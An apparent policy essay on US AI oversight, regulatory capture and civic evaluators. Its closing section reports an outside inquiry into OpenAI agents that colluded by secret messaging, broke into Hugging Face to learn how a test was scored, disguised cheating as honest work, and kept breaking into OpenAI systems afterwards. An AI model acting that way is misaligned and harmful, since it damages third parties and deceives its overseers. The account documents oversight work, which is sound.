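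The government may well have had good reasons for caution. In April, Anthropic itself had judged its most capable model too dangerous for general release and confined it to a few partners working on cyber defence. Gadinis (2026) recounts in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* that Anthropic widened access in July, after federal officials had signed off. Both leading developers also came under pressure, which makes these episodes weaker evidence of favouritism than the Pentagon dispute. But Anthropic received an order, whereas OpenAI received a request. The difference could reflect the models' capabilities or how officials felt about the two companies, and outsiders cannot tell which without published reasons.

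Who does the testing also matters. The June order lets the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government systems, decide which models are capable enough to count, based on classified tests. When news of the plan emerged in May, Hatheway (2026) objected in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that a review staffed by intelligence officials and designed with the industry would not be independent. She wanted researchers from outside the intelligence agencies and the industry to test for a wider range of public concerns, such as privacy.

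Tech Policy Press' *Trump Abandons FDA for AI Proposal* describes a split among White House officials over Anthropic's Mythos model. One group saw the model as a national security emergency, while another, around the venture capitalist David Sacks, saw it as a competitive asset that needed protection from regulation. Ordinary users' concerns feature little in either view.

### Who can dismiss the regulator?

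For most of the past century, when Congress wanted to keep a regulator at some distance from the White House, it usually set up a commission whose members the president appointed but could dismiss only for good reason. The best-known example is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), founded in 1914. A president could dismiss its five commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office", and no more than three could come from one party. The Supreme Court upheld this protection in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), reasoning that the FTC's work resembled that of a legislature or a court more than that of the executive.

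In March 2025, Trump dismissed both of the FTC's Democratic commissioners. He did not accuse them of misconduct, and his only stated reason was that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued and won in a lower court. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against her and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*.

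According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the Court's majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president. Officials who use that power are the president's deputies, so the president must be able to supervise and therefore dismiss them. The Court held that the modern FTC uses executive power when it makes rules, brings cases and decides them, so Congress cannot protect its commissioners from dismissal.

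The Court treated the Federal Reserve, which sets US monetary policy, differently. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, it decided by five votes to four that Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor whom Trump had tried to remove, could stay in office while her case continued. The majority relied largely on history. The founders had feared political manipulation of the money supply, and the First and Second Banks of the United States had operated independently of presidential control. The majority saw the Federal Reserve as part of that tradition. The same argument could hardly protect an AI regulator, which would have no eighteenth-century predecessor.

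Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, argues that three federal plans for overseeing AI would each give the last word to someone the president can dismiss at will. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a new cabinet agency, Senator John Thune wants an office that could block a model's release, and the Treasury wants an industry body that reports to one of its own officials. In September, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Gadinis reads this as a warning about any federal AI agency and would prefer independent standards and outside auditors, as in accounting.

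A federal AI regulator who displeased the president could no longer count on keeping her job, so she would lack independence, but she could still be useful. The president cannot rewrite the statute she enforces, and people harmed by her decisions can often challenge them in court. Presidents could dismiss the heads of the Food and Drug Administration and the Environmental Protection Agency long before 2026, and both agencies have often enforced the law against powerful industries. *Slaughter* concerns only the president's powers, so it does not change the position of regulators in California, New York and Europe.

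Chief Justice John Roberts regards that as a strength. He wrote that officials must be removable to "remain accountable to the President, and the President to the people", as quoted in Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). On this view, an independent commissioner has a great deal of power, but no voter can remove them, even indirectly. Bovens's definition of accountability partly supports Roberts, because an official who can lose their post has someone to answer to. But an election is a poor way to correct the treatment of a single AI company, because voters judge a president on everything at once, every four years, and a president in a second term cannot run again.

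The Trump v. Slaughter ruling most damages the government's neutrality between political parties. Only Republicans remain on the FTC, which is now investigating Anthropic and OpenAI. DiResta, Genn and colleagues (2026), in *What the Trump v. Slaughter Decision Means for Independent Agency-Regulated Companies*, expect sharper swings in enforcement and suggest that some companies might benefit from delaying a case if they expect a friendlier commission. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, argues that the administration's new interest in testing AI models will not by itself undo the politicisation of the agencies that must do the testing.

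Some swings in policy are legitimate, because voters who elect a different party can expect different rules. In an order published in December 2025, Trump said he had revoked his predecessor's "attempt to paralyze this industry" (Federal Register, 2025). But officials act unfairly when they decide a particular case by the company's politics, and Trump's "radical left" post about Anthropic is the clearest sign of that so far.

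### Promoting and policing

In October 2026, Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the federal government's work on AI, which he had renamed "super intelligence". He told it to keep America in the lead and to protect Americans' interests, according to ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026). The Force reports directly to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles (Hindustan Times, *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*), and has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*).

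Some leaders of the Super Intelligence Force hold other posts that make neutrality difficult. Andrew Ferguson is helping to promote the AI industry while the FTC, which he chairs, investigates its two leading companies. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, whose memo the Pentagon used against Anthropic, will build the system through which Anthropic and its rivals are to warn the government of hacks and other incidents. A company that has been in a dispute with Michael might hesitate to tell him everything that has gone wrong.

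The chairman is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who sees no conflict between promoting AI and keeping it safe. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* quotes him as saying, "We promoted both aviation and safety at the same time." He added that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which he once chaired, had promoted investment while protecting investors. He has a point, because few people will fly with an airline they think is unsafe, and businesses may avoid AI systems known for breaking into computers.

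However, the history of aviation is less encouraging than Clayton suggests. Congress had told the Federal Aviation Administration to promote air travel as well as regulate it. In 1996, after a ValuJet crash killed 110 people, Congress rewrote the agency's mandate to make safety the highest priority. Congress had gone further with nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated reactors until the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished it and gave regulation to a separate body.

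The two goals conflict most when safety requires delay. In the autumn of 2026, Amodei called for companies to pace the development of new models, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX supported him. Clayton rejected a pause, arguing that other countries would carry on without America. Scott Kupor, another of the Force's leaders, argued much the same in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. They may be right about other countries, but people whose job is to keep America ahead have a reason to reject a pause however strong the evidence of danger.

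The Force has challenged AI companies as well as supporting them. Its first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, and its leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". Kupor wants the government to be able to check companies' safety claims for itself. At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the Force commissioned a report on AI risk but discussed no new laws or rules. It then had 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI.

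One body can probably both promote and police an industry if a law sets safety requirements that the body cannot trade away. No such law governs the Super Intelligence Force, and the president can change its priorities at any time.

### Secrets and censorship

In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team in contact with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The companies had found weaknesses in cryptography and told the government about them.

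The NSA has mixed interests. It protects American systems, so it wants weaknesses repaired, but it also spies on foreign systems and may want to exploit some weaknesses before anyone repairs them. The public mostly needs the repairs, although it would also suffer if criminals learned of a weakness first. A short pause could therefore serve both the public and the agency, and the reported request does not show whose interests the NSA had in mind. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies announced no pause but said they had restricted access to the findings. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because other countries and laboratories may make the same discoveries.

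National security is itself a public interest, so security measures are not always self-serving. Most people want their government to stop hostile states from reading hospital records or shutting down a power grid. But the evidence is usually secret, so the public cannot check whether a restriction protects them or the agency. Judges and legislators with security clearance can check on the public's behalf, if the government lets them see the evidence and they are willing to question it.

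China's AI rules protect the government as well as the public. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect in August 2023, require AI providers to prevent discrimination and respect privacy, as many countries' laws do, but also to uphold "core socialist values". They forbid content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system or that harms the country's image. A chatbot could break these rules by giving false medical advice that endangers its user, but also by accurately describing the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, which doesn't put the user in danger.

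Leicht writes that the Chinese Communist Party places political officials inside much of the industry. This is one reason he would rather put independent evaluators than government staff inside American AI companies.

The US government officially opposes political control of AI models' output. In March 2026, a White House framework asked Congress to let Americans seek redress when an agency tries to "dictate the information provided by an AI platform". Reason's *Trump Just Released a Framework To Govern AI* (2026) found this request ironic so soon after the attack on Anthropic. But the US is still very different from China. Anthropic sued its government, won in one court and kept criticising official policy, while a Chinese developer would have little hope of doing the same.

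### People abroad

No government promises foreigners the same protection as its own citizens, and voters might well object if one did. The June export controls, for example, targeted foreign users. China's measures apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China, so a Chinese company that sells a chatbot only abroad does not have to follow their rules on discrimination and privacy.

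National governments exist partly to favour their own citizens, but AI systems can harm people in many countries at once. The temporary US block on British testers in autumn 2026 shows how this preference can hurt both countries. Gadinis notes that before OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, Britain's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting past the model's safeguards, and published the result. That warning was useful to Americans too. US authorities could have examined new models themselves without making the British wait.

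People abroad must rely mainly on their own governments. The European Commission can keep a model out of a market that no large company wants to lose, and Britain got its access back by lobbying. A small, poor country may have neither a valuable market nor much influence in Washington, even though the same AI agents can break into its hospitals and banks.

### Which kinds of neutrality survive?

Most of these cases come from a single American administration, so they cannot show that state oversight fails everywhere. The European Commission questioned both OpenAI and Anthropic about their break-ins. Florida's Republican attorney general and California's Democratic one have both sued OpenAI, which suggests that party loyalty does not decide everything. When several governments oversee the same company, one can act if another favours the company, and if one treats it unfairly, the others may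 be fairer. The US federal government has been trying to weaken this check. The December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, according to EPIC's *Executive Order Outlines Concepts of Plan for AI Regulation*.

A company can still demand that the government treat it and its competitors neutrally, and it sometimes wins in court. Such claims depend on published criteria and written reasons. Lin could assess the case against Anthropic because the government had to produce the record behind its decision. A company that receives an unexplained phone call has much less evidence to give a judge.

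Federal regulators are now much less likely to be neutral between political parties, because *Slaughter* removed the main protection for officials who resist the White House. State regulators can be partisan too, but they do not all answer to the same party.

How neutral a government is depends on what it stands to gain. An attorney general who sues over harm to children usually wants much the same thing as the parents. But the Pentagon has a large stake of its own when it decides the limits on military AI, as does the NSA when it decides what researchers may publish about cryptography. An overseer outside the executive branch is most valuable in these cases, but they would also be the hardest for it to investigate because much of the evidence is classified.

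National governments are hardly neutral between citizens and foreigners, because they answer to their own voters. An international body could only partly correct this, because its member governments would still decide what it was allowed to see.

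## Can citizen groups keep a regulator from being captured?

A regulator can withstand pressure from the White House and still end up serving the companies it regulates, a problem economists call regulatory capture. George Stigler made the idea famous in 1971, when he argued that "regulation is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit" (quoted in Carpenter and Moss, *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, 2014). Stigler thought capture was more or less inevitable, and his remedy was less regulation. Others have tried to prevent capture without cutting regulation. One of the more ambitious proposals would give a citizen group some of the regulator's powers.

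### How capture happens

A rule can do the public a lot of good and still have few people willing to fight for it. Suppose a new testing rule would cost five AI companies $100 million each and spare 250 million people an average of $4 of harm. The public would gain $1 billion, twice what the companies would lose. But each company would have a reason to spend millions fighting the rule, while a citizen who wrote one letter supporting it would probably lose more than $4 worth of time. *Democracy and Industry Capture of the Executive* makes the general point that industry efforts often go unchallenged because the public fails to organise.

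Regulators also depend on companies for information, because a developer usually knows more than anyone else about what its model can do. The developer can take advantage of this without lying, by choosing which risks to measure and how to describe the results.

Staff move between regulators and industry too. In 2011 a member of the Federal Communications Commission left to become a vice-president of Comcast, a company the commission regulated, after casting pivotal votes in several decisions that favoured the industry. An official who hopes for a job at an AI company may likewise treat it leniently. But there are few AI experts, and an agency that refused to hire anyone from the industry might not understand what it was regulating.

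Campaign money influences regulators mainly through the legislators who write the statutes and can pressure agencies. Companies can also threaten a regulator with lawsuits or political trouble. Capture can happen without money or threats, too. In a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book, James Kwak describes "cultural capture", in which regulators who spend their days with an industry start to share its assumptions, perhaps without noticing.

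### Suspicion and proof

Carpenter and Moss think that people diagnose capture far too easily. One of their examples is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney expected the commission, which regulated the railways, to take "the business and railroad view of things" in time. The letter shows only that one interested observer expected the railways to capture their regulator, though scholars have quoted it ever since as evidence that they did.

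Carpenter and Moss set a three-part standard for anyone alleging capture. The accuser should first give an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could refute, and then show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's. The third part is to show that the industry intended the change, acted to bring it about and plausibly caused a good part of it. Evidence that a policy benefits an industry is not enough by itself.

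The public interest is the hardest part to define. Carpenter suggested in ProMarket using the statute as the measure, since elected representatives passed it. That works well when an agency neglects an existing law, but it helps less with AI, where much of the argument is about which laws to pass.

Capture can push policy in opposite directions, and critics accuse AI companies of pushing it in both. Stigler worried about established firms using regulation to keep competitors out. Carpenter and Moss think a more common problem in recent decades has been "corrosive capture", in which firms get rules weakened or left unenforced.

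### Lobbying and election money

Washington lobbyists earned a record of almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying*, 2026). In early 2026, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI together had 307 lobbyists (Fortune, 2026), more than one for every two members of Congress. Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying from July to September, the most of any big technology company (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026).

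The frontier AI companies spend less on lobbying, but their spending is growing fast. Anthropic spent $3.1 million in all of 2025 and more than $3.5 million in the first half of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). It spent another $2.1 million in the third quarter, and OpenAI spent $1.5 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). OpenAI lobbied on subjects including security tests for its most advanced models, safety oversight and antitrust protection for companies that share information. Some of this lobbying may well be in the public interest, because companies that can warn one another about attacks are easier to defend.

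Two rival networks put much more money into the 2026 midterm elections. Leading the Future, which wants light federal regulation, had $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). Public First, which wants stricter oversight, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

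NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and 41 of its 48 candidates won, while Public First spent more than $63 million and 10 of its 17 won. Leading the Future's record looks better than it is because many of its candidates had safe seats.

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Leading the Future's side spent about $8 million against him, and Public First's side about $15 million for him. He lost the Democratic primary 39% to 35%, according to UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*.

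The Bores race is good evidence of intent but does not prove capture. Bores's law still takes effect in January 2027, so no policy has changed. His supporters outspent his opponents by nearly two to one, so it is hard to say that money beat him. The race could still frighten other legislators into dropping AI bills. Proving that would require finding a bill that its sponsor weakened or abandoned, and evidence that the sponsor did so out of fear of the industry's money.

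The late amendments that narrowed SB 53's whistleblower protections may be a better test. The bill's stated aims offer a measure of the public interest, and its drafts show how the text changed. Proof of capture would also require letters, meeting records or testimony showing that legislators narrowed the wording because developers asked them to.

In Europe, the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl objected in 2025 that model developers had been able to attend special workshops with the drafters of the code of practice for general-purpose AI, while civil society groups had fewer chances to speak. Unequal access is a good reason for suspicion, but the drafters also needed to know what developers could do, so the workshops alone are weak evidence of capture. A critic would need to find a safeguard that was dropped between drafts after companies objected to it, and show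 that the drafters had no good independent reason to remove it.

The side that spends more does not always win, either. Technology industry donors put hundreds of millions of dollars into the midterms, mostly behind Republicans. Many of the candidates they backed lost (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, 2026). Democrats took both houses of Congress, and several of them have promised to investigate AI companies (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). When voters care a lot about an issue, the public's interest is less diffuse than Stigler assumed.

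### Do safety rules protect large developers?

The opposite charge is that large developers want safety rules because smaller rivals could not afford to follow them. The scientist Gary Marcus warned in *Two models of AI oversight* in 2023 that governments might make rules that "entrench the incumbents whilst doing too little for humanity". FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has called the leading companies' safety campaign a way to lock out competitors.

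An unsigned opinion article in AI Central applies the charge of regulatory capture to the White House accord of September 2026. The accord calls for companies to monitor their models, set up internal verification teams, hire outside auditors and put a board committee in charge, and says such measures "may make sense to codify into laws and regulations" later. According to the article, the companies that signed already do most of this, so a similar law would cost them little, while a smaller developer would have to build everything from scratch.

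That is plausible, but the article offers no evidence of what the companies intended. Carpenter and Moss discuss a similar case, in which large textile firms stopped asking the government to change a US standard for cotton dust once they had met it. The economist Kip Viscusi took this as a sign that the firms now valued the standard as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that the standard could also have survived because the public supported it or because American laws are hard to change.

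In California, the text of SB 53 is evidence against the charge, because its computing threshold exempts small start-ups and it imposes its heavier duties only on companies with large revenues. However, computing gets cheaper every year, and Ball warns in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that thresholds based on a model's characteristics will eventually cover smaller firms. The revenue threshold would still exempt them from the heavier duties.

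To prove this kind of capture, a critic would have to show that a rule burdens small developers more than safety requires, that large developers wanted it partly for that reason, and that their lobbying helped get it adopted. Internal emails could provide evidence of the motive. Marcus would put less weight on motive, because although he thought OpenAI's Sam Altman was at least partly sincere when he asked the Senate for regulation, he argued that what matters is the rules governments end up with. He is probably right for a legislator deciding how to vote, since a company can sincerely worry about a danger and also stand to profit from the remedy.

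### A third party at the table

Ayres and Braithwaite set out a remedy for capture in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), having introduced it in an article the year before. They call it tripartism, because it adds a public interest group to the usual two parties, the regulator and the firm. The group gets three powers:

1. **Information.** The group and all its members can see everything the regulator sees.
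2. **A seat.** The group takes part when the regulator and the firm negotiate.
3. **Enforcement.** The group can sue or prosecute under the same law as the regulator.

Their simplest example is a factory with a trade union. The workers elect a safety representative, who walks round with the government inspector, joins the discussion afterwards and receives the report. If the inspector ignores a dangerous machine, the representative can take action instead. Most Australian states had recently introduced something like this. Victoria had 14,000 workplace representatives and only 200 government inspectors.

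Ayres and Braithwaite wanted to solve a dilemma. Regulation often works best when regulators and firms cooperate, because a firm that trusts its regulator will admit problems and fix things that no rule mentions. But cooperation also makes capture easier. Braithwaite and a colleague had studied 96 Australian agencies and found more cooperation where an agency dealt with few firms in a single industry, where the same inspectors kept visiting the same firms, and where many inspectors had worked in the industry. The same conditions favor capture, and even bribery, because each side has time to learn whether it can trust the other with a corrupt bargain. An agency that oversaw only frontier AI companies would probably meet most of these conditions.

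The usual precautions against capture weaken cooperation between inspectors and firms. An agency can rotate its inspectors, but then they and the firms don't build trust. If a legislature replaces an inspector's judgement with detailed rules, the inspector cannot accept a better solution that the rules did not foresee. Tripartism keeps both the relationship and the inspector's discretion, and adds a citizen group to monitor them.

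### A worked example

The model is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Suppose a regulator and an AI developer meet every few months to discuss safety tests. The developer can comply in good faith or evade by running only the tests it expects to pass. The regulator can be flexible about technical breaches or strictly enforce every rule. These payoffs are invented, and higher numbers are better.

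| | Regulator is flexible | Regulator is strict |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer complies** | Developer 6, regulator 6 | Developer 0, regulator 8 |
| **Developer evades** | Developer 8, regulator 0 | Developer 3, regulator 3 |

If the regulator and the developer meet only once, the regulator does better by being strict, whether the developer complies (a payoff of 8 rather than 6) or evades (3 rather than 0). The developer likewise does better by evading, whatever the regulator does. Both therefore get 3, although both would have got 6 if the developer had complied and the regulator had not been strict.

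Repeated meetings can fix this. Suppose the regulator starts out flexible and answers any evasion by being strict at the next meeting. A developer that starts evading and never stops gains 2 points the first time and loses 3 each time after. If it expects to keep meeting the regulator, it should comply.

Capture breaks this arrangement. Ayres and Braithwaite model a captured regulator as one that cares about the firm's payoff as well as its own. If it weights the two equally, tolerating evasion is worth 4 to it (half of 0 plus half of 8), while punishing evasion is worth 3. It therefore stops punishing, and the developer can evade at every meeting for a payoff of 8 each time.

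Some sympathy for the developer is useful, though. A regulator that gave the developer's payoff a weight of 30% would still prefer to punish evasion (a payoff of 3, against 2.4 for leniency), but would no longer prefer to be strict with a developer that complied (5.6, against 6 for leniency). Ayres and Braithwaite call this "efficient capture" and want to keep it.

A citizen group with the regulator's original payoffs would sue when the captured regulator lets an evasion pass, because it gets 3 for taking the developer to court and 0 for doing nothing. The developer then gets 3 instead of 8. Complying would have brought it 6, so it should comply even though it has captured the regulator.

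This works only if the group can tell compliance from evasion. If it couldn't, its best choice in this example would be to sue every time. Even if it thought there was a 90% chance that the developer was complying, suing would be worth 7.5 points on average, compared with 5.4 for holding back. The developer would then have little reason to comply, because it would expect a lawsuit either way.

A seat in the negotiations between a regulator and a firm lets a citizen group object before the firm spends money. Ayres and Braithwaite describe a firm that agrees on a pollution plan with its regulator and buys the equipment. An environmental group then finds out and campaigns until the regulator demands a different solution, so the firm pays twice.

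Even with a seat at the table and the knowledge that the developer was complying, a citizen group would gain by suing at a single meeting (a payoff of 8 against 6). Ayres and Braithwaite rely on the group wanting to come back to the table and on other participants disapproving of unreasonable behaviour, but this is more a hope about how people will behave than a result of the game.

Tripartism also makes capture more expensive. Suppose evading a rule is worth $10 million to a developer, and winning over any one body costs $3 million. Capturing the regulator alone would be profitable, but capturing the regulator and three groups would cost $12 million, more than the developer would gain. The stakes in AI may be much higher. In the earlier example of a company that refused an audit, the extra sales came to $8 billion a year, enough to buy a great many groups. Tripartism would then depend on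 some groups refusing to be bought. Ayres and Braithwaite think some would, and ask what company would be foolish enough to try to bribe the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader.

### Problems with the group

A company might capture the group as well as the regulator. Ayres and Braithwaite answer that the group's seat must always be open to challengers. They borrow the idea from economics, where a firm with few competitors may still keep its prices low if a new competitor could easily enter the market. They argue that rival groups should be able to compete for the seat, and that members should be able to vote out a representative who has grown too friendly with the company. They also argue that the state should give power only to democratic groups, and should move the seat from groups losing public support to groups gaining it.

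Holding representatives accountable doesn't require everyone to pay attention. One of the two authors had led Australia's federation of consumer organisations, which placed representatives on many government committees. Hardly anyone read the minutes, but enough people did to remove a representative now and then.

It does require challengers, and frontier AI may not have enough. METR has the expertise, but the public cannot vote out its staff. A large consumer organisation has members but probably few people who can test a model. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, a critique of the book, argues that the book understates how subtle and varied interest groups' influence can be. An AI company could win over a group without bribing anyone, for example by funding its research or hiring its best staff, and the group's members might see nothing wrong.

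A group could also be too zealous. One study of workplace safety in 34 American states found that enforcement was less effective where workers were more involved. Ayres and Braithwaite reply that workers may have become involved because enforcement was bad. The study also measured involvement by the number of complaints workers filed, which is much weaker than having a role in regulatory decisions. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that exclusion makes groups more extreme, because a group with no influence over results can offer its supporters only dramatic gestures.

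Even a citizen group with extreme demands may bring the outcome closer to what the law requires. Suppose the law requires ten weeks of testing, the developer wants six and the regulator asks for ten. If they split the difference, they settle on eight. If a group asks for twelve and all three positions count equally, the average is a little over nine. A group that demanded thirty weeks would push the result well past the legal requirement, but the developer could refuse and make the group persuade a judge.

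Weakness may be the more common problem. Ayres and Braithwaite cite a study of joint safety committees in which managers and workers usually agreed quickly on practical fixes. When they disagreed, managers sometimes announced a decision without giving reasons, and the workers gave way. Those workers at least knew their workplace, whereas members of a citizen group overseeing an AI developer would often know less than the developer about the system they were discussing.

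Ayres and Braithwaite want the state to pay for citizen groups' lawyers and technical advisers, and they accept that tripartism will fail without this support. Braithwaite (2005) later suggested that poorer countries could pay fees for successful private prosecutions. This might help a small group afford a case against an AI company, but it would also reward the zealous lawsuits that tripartism is meant to discourage.

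Secrecy is a harder problem. Ayres and Braithwaite mostly had factories, pollution and nursing homes in mind, where a leaked inspection report does little harm. An AI regulator may hold details of an unrepaired security flaw, or test results that would help someone build a weapon. Sharing these with every member of a group would be reckless. The state could give security clearance to one or two representatives, but then ordinary members could not judge whether those representatives had done well, and challengers would not know what to challenge. The regulator could partly solve this by telling members which tests took place, whether the model passed and what it decided as a result, while keeping the dangerous details secret.

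Ayres and Braithwaite call their case "purely theoretical" and say tripartism needs trials in particular industries. They also suggest the more modest aim of making citizen groups credible watchdogs, even if they never match the industry's influence.

### What current AI laws give outsiders

SB 53 gives outsiders little access or power. Citizen groups can read large developers' published safety frameworks but not their incident reports. They have no right to take part when officials deal with a developer, or to sue a developer for breaking the law.

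The EU's AI Act offers somewhat more. Article 67 creates an advisory forum that includes civil society as well as industry. The forum advises on how to apply the Act but does not join negotiations with individual companies. Article 110 brings the Act under the EU's rules on representative actions, which let approved consumer organisations ask a court to stop a breach that harms consumers collectively. This is the closest the Act comes to the third of Ayres and Braithwaite's powers. But a consumer organisation has no general right to see the Commission's files, so it would often have to find the evidence itself. It might also struggle to bring a case like the Hugging Face attack, where the immediate victim was a business.

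## What have independent evaluators and watchdog groups achieved?

Because AI laws give outsiders little access, civic overseers have had to rely on what companies agree to show them and on what anyone can see, such as released models and published promises. They have still uncovered information the public would not otherwise have. It is much harder to show that their findings changed what a company did.

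### Who they are

Besides testing models, METR increasingly investigates how companies build them. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5 before release. METR used AI to review the model's written reasoning and found many cases of cheating, but concluded that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also filled in an "assurance checklist", and its answers made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. In 2026, METR's Frontier Risk Report documented dozens of incidents in which AI agents misbehaved, across all the major companies, according to The Decoder.

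Other evaluators are more specialised. SecureBio tests what models can do in dangerous areas of biology and how well their safeguards work. Redwood Research studies how people might lose control of AI. Transluce makes software for analysing the behaviour of AI agents, and it founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators that sets common standards (Transluce's *Governance*). The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) works mainly on how AI companies should be audited. The field has a few dozen organisations worldwide, according to an estimate in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

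Published scorecards need much less cooperation from companies. The best known is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology. Outside experts grade each company on areas such as risk assessment, governance and information sharing. In the July 2025 edition, Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+, and no company scored above a D for its plans to keep very advanced AI under control.

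Grades are easy to compare, and a company cannot veto them. But the graders work mostly from public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire, so a company could improve its grade by publishing more without becoming safer. The institute chooses the panel and also campaigns for strict limits on the companies it grades, so a company with a bad grade can fairly ask how the institute chose the panel.

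The campaigning watchdogs include Encode, which helped bring about SB 53, and the Midas Project, a small non-profit that monitors whether AI companies keep their promises.

### METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI itself asked for the best-known civic investigation of an AI company so far. On 21 July 2026, it admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Eight days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that METR and Redwood Research would assess the models' behavior. The team was Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist.

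The two sides agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, why they did it, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether the test's design had contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question, and the other six resembled questions METR had already proposed for similar investigations. OpenAI also set the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the data came from the final week.

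The investigators expected to spend two days at OpenAI, but they found gaps in the data, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. At first they had about 285 records of individual agents' work, which OpenAI had selected. By the end they had about 1,300, including the agents' raw reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had improvised. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they checked for missing records by trying to trace a random sample of 100 messages to agents in their collection. Wijk and colleagues estimate that the agents they had records for produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

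About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received test problems that could not be solved in the permitted way, and had started looking for ways to cheat.

The investigators also corrected OpenAI's first account of why its models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had said in July that the models did it to get solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues found that the models could already produce the answers and broke in mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could pass off their cheating as honest work. Hiding the answers better would therefore not remove the motive for a similar break-in.

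The inquiry had serious limits. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had shut down and locked away even from its own researchers. The investigators therefore could not test how it would behave in other circumstances. The agreement also ruled out several of the most important questions:

- whether the break-in was part of a wider pattern
- how training had produced the behaviour
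- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked
- whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate

The inquiry did not cover the unapproved message boards that agents had been using during training since May, or the fact that agents continued to break into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

There was also far too much material for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They used roughly $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free. They report that these AI assistants made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. The researchers did not catch the assistants lying, but they are not confident they would have noticed.

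OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed some details of how the main model was trained and used. The investigators could tell readers if OpenAI had removed anything important that they were not allowed to describe, and they reported no such removals beyond those noted in the text. They also changed some of the report's structure, emphasis and tone after OpenAI's comments.

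The inquiry report came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI said it had begun to monitor its agents' reasoning and actions more closely and to isolate models under test more securely. She notes that OpenAI still had not published the exact instructions it gave the agents.

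The inquiry probably did not cause these changes. OpenAI was already tightening its controls on 21 July, before it reached an agreement with the investigators, and was taking advice from the security firm CrowdStrike. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* acknowledges only that the outside assessment "informed its own analysis". The inquiry's clearest achievement was to give the public a better explanation of what had happened.

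### Levels of assurance

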